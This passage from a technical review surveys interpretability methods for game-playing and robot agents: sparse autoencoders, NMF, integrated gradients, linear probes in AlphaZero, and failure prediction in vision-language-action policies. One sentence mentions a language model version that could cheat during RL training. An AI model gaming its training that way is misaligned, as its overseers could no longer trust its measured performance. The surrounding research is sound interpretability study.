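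Joining features with "or" produces this combination, because adding a feature can never lower the group's recall but can add false alarms. Suppose the agent chooses bucket 2 in 250 of 1,000 decisions, and ten features are each active in 80 of those decisions and 20 others. Each feature has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.32. Their correct activations overlap but can together cover all 250 decisions, which raises the group's recall to 1. If their false alarms all fall on different decisions, they add up to 200, and the group's precision drops to 250/450, or 0.56. With four buckets, a group that was always active would have an average precision of 0.25, so 0.513 is better than that baseline but still far from precise.

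The definition also sets no minimum for how often a feature must be active. The SAE has thousands of features (one is numbered 8720), so a few that are active only a handful of times may reach 0.8 by chance.

A further difficulty is that Tan and colleagues added a third term to the SAE's training objective:

α‖G(f) − ℓ‖²

Here ℓ is the list of scores the agent gives to its possible actions, G is a linear function that predicts those scores from the feature activations, and α is 0.1. An ordinary SAE, like NMF, can miss a direction that matters to the agent's choice if leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. The added term penalizes that omission. This is reasonable if the goal is to find features relevant to decisions, but the training then partly builds action features into the dictionary, so finding them there is weak evidence that the agent's own representation divides up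 that way. The bucket scores are most affected, because the bucket is part of the action. The shape scores are more informative, since the agent outputs coordinates and not shapes. Tan and colleagues do not report a second SAE with α = 0, which would have shown how much the term contributes.

One feature is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing rule 2. Another, feature 8720, is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2, which fits rule 1. Both descriptions are based on the 64 decisions in which each feature was most active. None of the eight scored concepts is the rule itself, so it is unknown whether any feature represents which rule the agent has inferred. Tan and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature changes the agent's moves.

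### Dead features in Ms. Pacman

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained an SAE on a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The network's last hidden layer has 512 activations. The SAE had 2,048 features, kept the 50 largest, and was trained on data from 20,000 games.

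In a test on 1,000 further games, about 80 per cent of the features were never active. Researchers call such features dead, though some might respond to situations that did not come up. The dictionary was supposed to be four times as large as the layer, but only about 410 features were live, fewer than the layer's 512 units. With 50 features active per frame, the average live feature is active in about 12 per cent of frames, and DuPlessie regards features active in more than 10 per cent of frames as unlikely to be interpretable.

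Some of the other features are easy to interpret. Feature 55 is active in 1.05 per cent of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. Because this is the last hidden layer, the output weights directly show how each feature affects the network's output. Feature 55 favours going up or continuing left and disfavours turning round, which makes sense because the player has just eaten the dots behind it.

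Feature 1410 is active when the player loses its last life. It favours moving up and to the right, although the joystick has no effect at that point. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned a concept that brought it no benefit in training. That seems doubtful, because a deep Q-network learns to estimate future reward, which is zero after the last life. Recognising the end of the game therefore makes the estimate more accurate.

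In a follow-up with 24 networks, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025) found that SAEs trained on the best players consistently had 400 to 550 live features. Beyond a certain point, networks whose SAEs had fewer dead features tended to play worse, the opposite of what researchers expect from language models. The relationship was loose (R² = 0.33). DuPlessie suggests that the game may need only about 400 features, that something may make superposition less likely in these networks, or that the SAEs may have failed to generalise.

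The dead features may also have a more technical cause. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes identical SAEs that had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72 per cent on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. Features start out pointing in random directions. If a layer's activations all lie far from zero on the same side, a feature pointing the other way gets a negative input every time, so it is never active and training does not correct it. An SAE can learn to subtract the offset, but when the offset is large this takes so long that 75 to 90 per cent of features may still be dead after two million training steps. The Ms. Pacman layer sets negative values to zero, so its average activation is positive. DuPlessie's SAE did subtract a learned offset, but starting that offset at the true average would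 be a simple improvement to try.

Another common remedy is an extra training term that makes inactive features reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used this remedy and found that it takes much longer to work when few features may be active at once, especially in a large dictionary. Inactive features were already a problem when sparse autoencoders were first applied to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), some dictionaries had fewer live features than the layer had neurons.

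### Chess and Othello

Researchers began testing SAEs on board games because the facts about a position can be calculated. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied SAEs to the sixth layer of a chess model and an Othello model, and *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) compared SAEs with probes across the layers of an Othello model. These models were trained to continue game records, not to earn reward, so they belong to the history of the method more than to the evidence about RL agents. The same is true of Maia-2, which learned from human chess games. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Maia-2 and checked them against 93 labelled chess concepts, because a low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has captured anything about chess.

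Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, looked for features related to planning in Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play. He paired positions from a good continuation with positions from a worse one, and trained the SAE to separate what the two had in common from what differed. The SAE had 2,048 features for 256 activations, with about 73 features active at a time. It accounted for 81 per cent of the variation.

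Poupart presents features that seem to concern the protection of pieces and threats from rooks, and says he picked them by hand. Other features were less useful. One responded mostly to the corner square a1, regardless of what stood there. Another was active on nearly every square in one line of play and inactive in a different position, like an entry in a look-up table. Correlated data is a danger here too, because positions from one continuation are nearly identical and a single feature can efficiently reconstruct them all. A linear classifier that used all the features to tell good continuations from worse ones had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.578. Guessing would give about 0.5 if there were equal numbers of both.

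In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had better results on a newer Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. They used two kinds of module closely related to SAEs. The first, a transcoder, predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a stored vector. The second does the same for the parts of the network that carry information between squares. Each module had 16,384 features, with 30 active per square.

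Three chess players rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responded to one kind of situation. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, compared with 2.05 for the network's own neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for some features and checked them automatically. A feature for opposing knights had 100 per cent precision and recall. One for the destination square of the network's top-ranked move had 99.2 per cent precision and 78.7 per cent recall. One for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen had 71.5 per cent precision and 11.6 per cent recall.

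These recall figures are for single features, so they are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues. Lin and colleagues think low recall often means that their rule is too broad, because the network or the dictionary has split the concept into narrower cases. In the worst layers, their modules account for little more than 60 per cent of the variation in the original output, and whatever the agent does with the rest does not appear in any feature.

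### Comparison with single channels

SAEs are worth using only if their features improve on the network's existing units. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent trained by reward to push boxes onto targets. The SAE features were no better than single channels, and their F1 score for the agent's actions was 5.9 per cent lower. Similarly, most NMF factors in CoinRun were each close to a single channel. Small convolutional agents may have little superposition to undo.

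The same can happen in large networks. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) picked the best single feature for each of several text labels in three language models. A raw channel of the network's activations beat the SAE feature in all 18 comparisons, sometimes by very little. Lin and colleagues' chess ratings suggest the opposite, so which does better seems to depend on the network. Scoring the raw channels first takes a few minutes and shows whether there is anything for an SAE to improve on. Comparing with a random baseline is a further control.

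### Layer, size and sparsity

The layer a sparse autoencoder is trained on affects the kind of features it finds. In the last hidden layer, a feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate, but the features tend to concern the action itself. Lin and colleagues found features for the start and end squares of moves mostly in later layers, while their detectors for knights and pawns come from the first layer. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* used the sixth layer because probes could already recover many properties of the board there. Running a few quick probes is a sensible way to choose a layer.

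The limit on how many features can be active at once is a compromise. If it is too low, the reconstruction leaves out too much, and if it is too high, training does little to separate patterns. Poupart's SAE used 73 features to reconstruct 256 numbers, while Lin and colleagues used 30 for 1,024.

Dictionary size is harder to choose because it changes which features the SAE learns. In the two-unit example, suppose the agent doesn't use c, but often has a at 3 and b at 4 together. With two entries, the SAE learns a and b. With a third, it can lower its penalty by adding c as a feature for the combination. A larger dictionary may therefore replace general features with specific ones that the agent does not use as units. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that dictionaries of different sizes give different features, which makes it difficult to treat any one dictionary as the agent's true set.

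The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a paper titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Researchers could measure this effect in a given agent by training several SAEs with different starting values, running them on the same positions and correlating their feature activations. Poupart used this kind of correlation to compare SAEs from different layers and versions of Leela.

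The scale of the activations also affects which directions an SAE learns. Xiao and Wilson note that a network's final weights amplify some directions more than others. If the weights multiply one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second when an SAE learns from the output scores. In artificial data with known features, removing this scaling raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91, although the SAE received the same information in both cases. When Xiao and Wilson instead generated the features in the scaled space, removing the scaling made recovery worse. For policies that play a bargaining game and the card game Goofspiel, removing it improved the average reconstruction of the action scores. The true features of those policies are unknown, so it is unclear whether the learned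 directions came any closer to them.

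## What can a search for named concepts show?

With a probe, the researcher chooses a named concept, such as "the player to move is in check", and tests whether a simple model can predict it from the agent's activations. A program can repeat the test for hundreds of concepts, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. NMF and sparse autoencoders instead return patterns that a person then has to name.

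### How a probe works

In their study, a concept is any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The concept "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a count or a score. They built a probe for one concept at one block as follows.

1. Label. They took the positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and had a program compute the concept's value for each.
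2. Record. They ran the network on these positions and stored the block's 16,384 activations, z.
3. Fit. On up to 100,000 positions, they looked for the weights w and constant b that best predict the concept's value c.
4. Score. They tested the predictions on 30,000 other positions.

For a concept with a numerical value, fitting means minimising the average of (w·z + b − c)² plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts w·z + b into a probability.

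The score for numerical concepts is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. If three test positions have the values 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, half the positions have the concept and half do not, and the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

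The split between training and test data was by position, not by game, so similar positions from one game could appear in both sets. This probably matters little, because the 160,000 positions came from 100,000 games, an average of fewer than two per game.

The probe has to be simple, because a large network trained on the activations could learn to compute the concept itself, and its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that linear probes are used because, if such a limited model succeeds, the activations must already represent the concept in an accessible form.

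A simple probe also makes it meaningful to compare a block with the raw input. Every concept here is a function of the board, so the input already contains all the information needed to compute it. Layers can't add to this information, but they can put it into a form that a linear model can use. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the input maps. If a concept scores much higher at block 10 than at the input, the blocks up to that point have partly computed it.

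The comparison still depends on the probe's limits. The difference in material between the players is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, so an unrestricted linear model could compute it exactly from the input. This would require weights for more squares than the sparse probe can use. The sparse probe succeeded only on the trained network, which suggests that training produced a more compact representation of the difference.

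### The AlphaZero sweep

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. These are variants of 13 basic evaluations, such as mobility, king safety and threats, computed for each player and for different phases of the game. The researchers programmed the other 116 themselves, including forks, pins, possible captures and many features of pawn structure. Each saved version of the network needs one probe for each of the 209 concepts in each of its 20 blocks, or 4,180 in total.

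A what-when-where plot shows the scores for each concept on a grid, with depth in the network along one axis and training steps along the other. The untrained network provides another baseline, and probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere.

| Concept | What it measures | Scores in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
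| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could checkmate at once if it were their turn | Rise through all the blocks |
| Threats | Stockfish's rating of attacks on pieces | Peak early, then fall |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's rating of each side's combination of pieces | Peak early, then fall |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | How many of a player's pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their only bishop | Low even at their peak |

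Many concepts scored poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. The total score began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy changed from treating most opening moves alike to favouring the standard ones.

The result for mate threats is informative because the concept involves a move that nobody has played yet. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, rather than relying entirely on the tree search to do so.

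When a linear probe detects a concept best in an early block, the network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or later blocks may represent it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. In either case, a researcher who examined only the last layer, as in the t-SNE maps of Atari agents, could miss the concept.

McGrath and colleagues repeated the sweep on a second AlphaZero network, trained from different random starting weights, and got very similar plots. The similarity may not extend to particular moves. Across four training runs, the probability the network assigned to one standard reply in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, ranged from 5.5 to 92.8 per cent.

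### Concepts and the value function

A successful probe for king safety leaves open whether king safety affects AlphaZero's judgement of a position. To examine this, McGrath and colleagues reversed the regression and predicted the value function v from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). They fitted a new set of weights for each saved version of the network.

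When the only concepts were the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader evaluations, rescaled so that their weights could be compared. In the 2021 paper, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Imbalance contributed almost nothing, which fits the finding that its probe scores fall in later blocks.

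In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues use three training runs and revise these dates. They report that material and space (the number of safe central squares a player controls) already had weights distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable from zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000. The order is therefore more reliable than the exact dates, which depend on whether one looks for the first detectable effect or for a large one.

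The concept values in this regression come from the board, not from the network's activations. If the weight for king safety grows, AlphaZero's evaluations increasingly vary with Stockfish's measure of king safety, but the network could be computing something related instead.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, provided some independent support by studying games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought their evaluation of material was crude at 16,000 steps and solid at 32,000. The main improvement he noticed between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

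### Which layer and checkpoint to open

AlphaZero's developers saved the network every 1,000 steps for a million steps, so its 20 blocks give 20,000 combinations of block and version to study. A what-when-where plot can narrow these to a few.

A researcher who wants to know how the network computes whether a player is in check would examine the early blocks, where the probe's score climbs. A later block, after the score has levelled off, would contain the result but not the steps that led to it. If the score also jumps between 16,000 and 64,000 training steps, comparing versions of the network from before and after the jump may show what changed. An early block is also the better choice for studying Stockfish's threats, because that information is less accessible at the end of the network.

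McGrath and colleagues used their own plots in this way. They chose block 10 of the final network to study the errors of the probe for the total score, because the probe was highly accurate there.

### What the probe's errors can reveal

They looked at the 15 test positions, out of 30,000, with the largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens.

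Their explanation is that the two engines search differently. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for that capture. The network seems to represent something closer to "the score once this exchange is over" than to Stockfish's score. A researcher could program that as a new concept and check whether a probe predicts it better than it predicts Stockfish's score.

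This was the first combination of concept, block and version that they tried, so they did not choose it for its neat result. They still expect most probe errors to be simple failures of the regression. Errors are most likely to be useful for concepts that involve judgement, where the engine and the network can reasonably differ.

### What a score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues state that there is no value of r² above which a concept counts as present. They find a sharp rise to a high score more convincing than any fixed threshold, but describe this as an intuition.

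A high score can also come from a confounder, something that tends to occur with the concept. For example, a probe for mate threats might rely on the number of enemy pieces near the king. Testing on new positions does not rule this out, because the confounder occurs with the concept there too. Researchers also cannot always change one concept on the board without changing others. If a queen shields its king from an attacker, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), a paper on how to define a world model, notes that researchers usually combine probes with interventions to test whether a representation plays a causal role.

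Low scores are ambiguous as well. Suppose one channel is active on the square of any queen that the opponent can capture. The channel contains all the information, but a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the others. The sparsity penalty may also explain why so many of the poorly predicted concepts involve pawns, which are more numerous than other pieces. A non-linear representation would lower the score too. For a concept like threats, the score may also be low because the network identifies every threat but rates their importance differently from Stockfish.

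The list of concepts also has gaps. Most scores stop rising after about block 10, although the network has ten more blocks. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that the list does not cover.

### Hex and more recent sweeps

At about the same time, another group studied how AlphaZero-style agents represent and use concepts in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They found that the tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This makes sense, since AlphaZero trains the network to predict the results of the search, but it also means that a concept may influence play even when a probe of the network finds no sign of it. Concepts for short-term planning in the endgame were clearest in the final layers and those for long-term planning in the middle layers,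 so the last layer is a poor place to start looking for long-term plans in a Hex agent.

More recent sweeps mostly concern language models or models of recorded behaviour, and cover far fewer concepts. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closest in design to the AlphaZero plots. The researchers trained a network to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world and probed it for the current subgoal, which the training data did not label. They varied the layer and the number of training steps, and averaged the results over ten networks. Accuracy rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent roughly halfway through the network. At that stage, the network had learned from recorded behaviour, not from reward.

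RL on a language model usually starts from a network that already has extensive training, so sweeping over checkpoints may be less necessary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the directions for three concepts in a language model before RL and in two versions after it, one of which could cheat during training. The directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction), so a probe from the original model could be reused on the later ones. AlphaZero starts from random weights, so each version needs its own probes.

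Researchers can also search across the steps of a single agent run. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained a separate probe at each step of a language-model agent's run to distinguish success from failure. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tested whether activations just before an action predict that the agent will need something from memory. It compared those activations with the visible text and other observable data, which serve much the same purpose as the raw-input probe in chess. The paper describes its claims as predictive, not causal.

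### What named and label-free searches miss

A list of named concepts cannot include an idea that nobody has described. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse alternatives. For each comparison, they found a sparse direction along which AlphaZero's activations were larger in the preferred line. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that exemplified it and AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

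In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to e3. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the grandmaster described the concept's use in another position as "not natural", and no function in Stockfish 8 corresponds to it. Four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small and the players may have just learned to look for unusual moves. They also say that their method, like a linear probe, can miss concepts with non-linear representations.

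A label-free search can miss something that a probe finds easily, such as a mate threat. The probe's training data contained equal numbers of positions with and without the threat. NMF received randomly selected positions, where such threats are less common, and it tends to miss rare patterns. None of the factors that McGrath and colleagues describe marks a mate threat. One of the many unexplained factors might, but a researcher with only the factors would have had no particular reason to look for mate threats.

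## How can the search be pointed at what drives the agent's decisions?

A pattern can be clear, common and easy to name without affecting what the agent does. NMF and sparse autoencoders prioritise patterns that help to reproduce the activations, and probes detect only concepts that someone has already listed, so none of these methods gives priority to what the agent uses. In CoinRun, the first four of the 16 factors shown for the third layer responded to short walls, long walls, the left ends of platforms, and the speed indicator or left edge of the screen. Someone studying why the agent expects to fail a level would rather start with how it responds to saws.

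Researchers have tried several ways to prioritise the patterns that matter to an agent's decisions. They measure how much each pattern contributes to an output, look at moments when the agent's predictions turn out wrong, match patterns to the events and outcomes of a task, or describe the agent's behaviour before examining the inside of the network.

### Integrated gradients

The CoinRun researchers used attribution to divide the value function among the activations of a hidden layer. Let a be the layer's activations for a frame x, and let F be the part of the network that computes the value function from them, so that V(x) = F(a). The gradient ∂F/∂aᵢ measures how quickly the value changes when activation i changes by a tiny amount. The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by its gradient, but the gradient may have been quite different while the activation was smaller. The method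 of integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline at which every activation is zero:

attributionᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real activations. By the chain rule, the rate at which F(αa) changes with α is the sum of aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) over all the activations. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in F, so the contributions add up exactly:

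Σ attributionᵢ = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − V(baseline)

Suppose an output is the product of two activations with the values 2 and 3. The output is 6, compared with 0 at a baseline where both activations are zero. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12, which is twice the real change. Integrated gradients gives 3 for each, which is one way to divide an effect that depends on both. Setting either activation to zero would still lower the output by 6, so an attribution of 3 doesn't predict the effect of removing the activation.

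The researchers approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. In the example, this gives 3.3 for each activation, or 6.6 in total. Comparing the total with V(x) − V(baseline) is a quick check on the approximation.

In CoinRun, a few places on the screen accounted for most of the attribution. NMF had combined the network's channels into four, and in one frame, ten position-channel pairs carried more than 80 per cent of the total absolute attribution. This concentration may be another result of the agent's reliance on small configurations of pixels, and it means a person has only a few places to examine.

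### Factorising attributions

The researchers then applied NMF to the attributions instead of the activations. Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of the table. A factor can therefore have a positive attribution in one place and a negative one in another.

The advantage arises because NMF minimises squared error. Suppose a wall channel has an activation of 10 and an average gradient of 0.001, while a saw channel has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of −0.05. In a table of activations, the wall's squared entry is 25 times the saw's. In a table of attributions, each entry is the activation times the gradient, which gives 0.01 for the wall and −0.1 for the saw, so the saw's squared entry is 100 times the wall's. If NMF has only a few factors, it will use one for the saw when run on the attributions.

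The four attribution factors corresponded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. All of these plausibly matter to whether the agent survives and reaches the coin. Comparing them with the first four activation factors is not quite fair, because those came from a set of 16 that also included coins and saws. The researchers claim an advantage for attributions mainly when the number of factors is small. The attribution factors were again close to single channels, so switching from activations to attributions mostly changed which channels NMF selected.

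NMF can still miss rare patterns. The researchers displayed the attribution that the factors left out as an extra "residual" feature, so viewers can see which frames the factors describe poorly.

### Value, action or reward?

The value function is only one output that could be attributed. A pattern could raise the agent's estimate of success without changing how likely it is to take each action. To study why the agent jumps, a researcher could instead attribute the difference between the policy's scores for jumping and for moving right. Anything that raises both scores equally then cancels out.

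Yang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that explanations of actions can mislead. A driving agent may avoid an oncoming car by steering left by either 0.12 or 0.15, so an explanation that has to account for the exact number may highlight irrelevant details. Two agents may also both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to avoid a different ball. A method that only tries to reproduce the action would explain both moves the same way.

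Yang and colleagues instead train a second network to mask parts of the image while letting the original agent earn the same reward from what remains visible. The environment provides no gradient from actions to rewards, so they train the masking network by reinforcement learning too. They tested the method on Atari games and a driving simulator.

One objection to matching actions is that it explains the neural network and not the agent's purpose. But explaining the network is the aim of a mechanistic study, and the objection comes from work that masks the input image, not the hidden activations. Attribution to the value function is a reasonable compromise, because that function estimates expected reward and is computed inside the network.

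### When expectations fail

Another way to narrow the search is to look for moments when things turn out better or worse than the agent estimated. The CoinRun researchers did this with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a quantity that the agent's training algorithm already uses. It starts from the error in each step's estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and V(sₜ) the value function in the situation at that step. If the estimate was accurate, δₜ is close to zero on average. GAE adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

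GAEₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The researchers set γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, so the weight halves about every 13 steps. An unusually high or low result means that something unexpected happened or that the estimate was wrong.

In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall. The agent mistook it for a coin, and the value function jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for that frame only. If we treat γ as 1 and the other value estimates as accurate, the temporal-difference error is +0.03 on entering the frame and −0.03 on leaving it. GAE is then −0.03 at that frame but almost zero one step earlier, where the two errors nearly cancel, so it identifies the frame where the agent made the mistake.

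In another frame, the value fell from 94 to 85 per cent for one step. The agent had mistaken its own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a saw. A real saw was also on the screen, but the attribution display showed that most of the drop came from the character.

Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's actions. This is a weakness in a method meant to explain decisions, because a large error in the value function need not change an action. The frames it selects can also be hard to interpret. In the frame with the false saw, most factors had substantial positive and negative attribution at once, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

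Failed levels are a more direct source of consequential mistakes. In one, an enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent, which has no memory, drifted too far right and could not avoid the saw when it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent meant to land on moved out of view below the screen. In a third, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these examples by hand and note that an unlucky random choice of action often contributed to a failure, so a surprising outcome may not come from a faulty pattern.

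### Events in robot tasks

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA and π0.5, the main policies in three recent studies, learned by imitating demonstrations and have no value function on which to run attribution or check for errors. None of the studies describes training with rewards, so they give evidence about ways of ranking features but not about RL agents. All three use SAEs and test them mainly in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

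In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ranked features by whether their activation changes at recurring moments, such as a grasp or a release. They recorded 50 rollouts of each task, or 2,000 per policy.

1. Mark key moments. An algorithm finds the fewest points on the path of the robot's hand that reproduce the path closely when joined by straight lines.
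2. Group them. Within each task, the researchers clustered the moments by camera image, hand and gripper state, and progress through the task. They kept clusters that appeared in at least half of the rollouts.
3. Score the features. They took each feature's activation from five steps before a moment to five steps after it, subtracted the average, and measured how well the rest matched a pulse, a step up or a step down.
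4. Test the leaders. They set one top feature at a time to zero while the policy ran, and counted how often it still completed the task.

The key moments come from the robot's movement alone, so nobody can choose them to suit a feature. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by average activation near these moments and, separately, over the whole task, and they drew some active features at random. The table shows success rates after zeroing features at three of the places they tested. In π0.5, the backbone processes the images and the instruction, and the action expert computes the movements.

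| Place in the policy | No edit | Change at events | Average near events | Average over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, ranking by events clearly found more influential features than ranking by average activation. It had no such advantage in π0.5, where removing almost any highly active feature from the action expert stopped the robot from working, and no single feature in the backbone mattered much.

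The features also weren't specific to the events used to select them. Jin and colleagues took the top feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it both in the task with that event and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the task with the event and by 17.3 in the other task. The features are probably part of computations that many tasks share, such as reaching or grasping.

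The held-out results are similarly mixed. With three separately trained SAEs and 100 new combinations of task and starting position, zeroing the top action-expert features lowered success by 67 to 89 points on average. The effect is therefore repeatable, although any two of the SAEs shared at most two of their top five features. In another test, Jin and colleagues only partly weakened a feature, and made edits of the same size along other directions ranked the same way. Success in π0.5 fell from 99 per cent to 77 per cent for the SAE feature and to 79.5 per cent for a principal component. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the ranking rather than the SAE. No edit of this size had a reliable effect on OpenVLA.

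A high reconstruction score was also weak evidence that the SAE had kept the information the policy needs. The SAE for OpenVLA's layer 16 accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the activations, but when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with its reconstruction, the robot completed no tasks. Even at layer 31, the best layer, the success rate fell from 68 to 34.8 per cent. Their feature edits avoid this problem by leaving in place the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

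### Success and failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ranked SAE features by whether the whole rollout succeeded. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten LIBERO tasks, and 51.6 per cent of the rollouts succeeded. For each of 2,048 features, they took the 30 rollouts with the strongest sustained activation and counted how many had succeeded. The count was 1 for feature 480 and 28 for feature 1578. Feature 480 is often active when the gripper has stalled near an object such as a coffee pot.

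These success rates need a further control for the task. Three of the four features most strongly linked to failure had all 30 of their top rollouts in a single task, putting two coffee pots on a stove, where OpenVLA succeeded only 6 times out of 50. A feature that merely detected this task would have one success or none in its top 30 about 3 per cent of the time. With 2,048 features, a few could have so few successes by chance. The evidence for feature 480 is better, because its top rollouts come from four tasks.

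Rogers and colleagues held out 95 rollouts and trained simple models to predict failure from the preceding 40 steps. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models using the SAE features scored 0.81, and those using the raw activations scored 0.80. Failed runs last longer, which makes late predictions easy, but the score was already 0.68 in the first 80 steps.

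They also tested whether the warning came while the robot could still recover. To estimate when recovery was no longer possible, they restored saved simulator states from each failed run and let the policy try again four times from each state. Before that estimated point, the SAE features scored 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. At a strict threshold, the predictor warned in time of 33 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 14 per cent of successful runs.

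A vision-language model then described what happened when selected features became active. On held-out clips, the descriptions predicted feature activity with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when descriptions were swapped between features. One description did worse than chance. Rogers and colleagues did not edit any features, and they regard the features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes.

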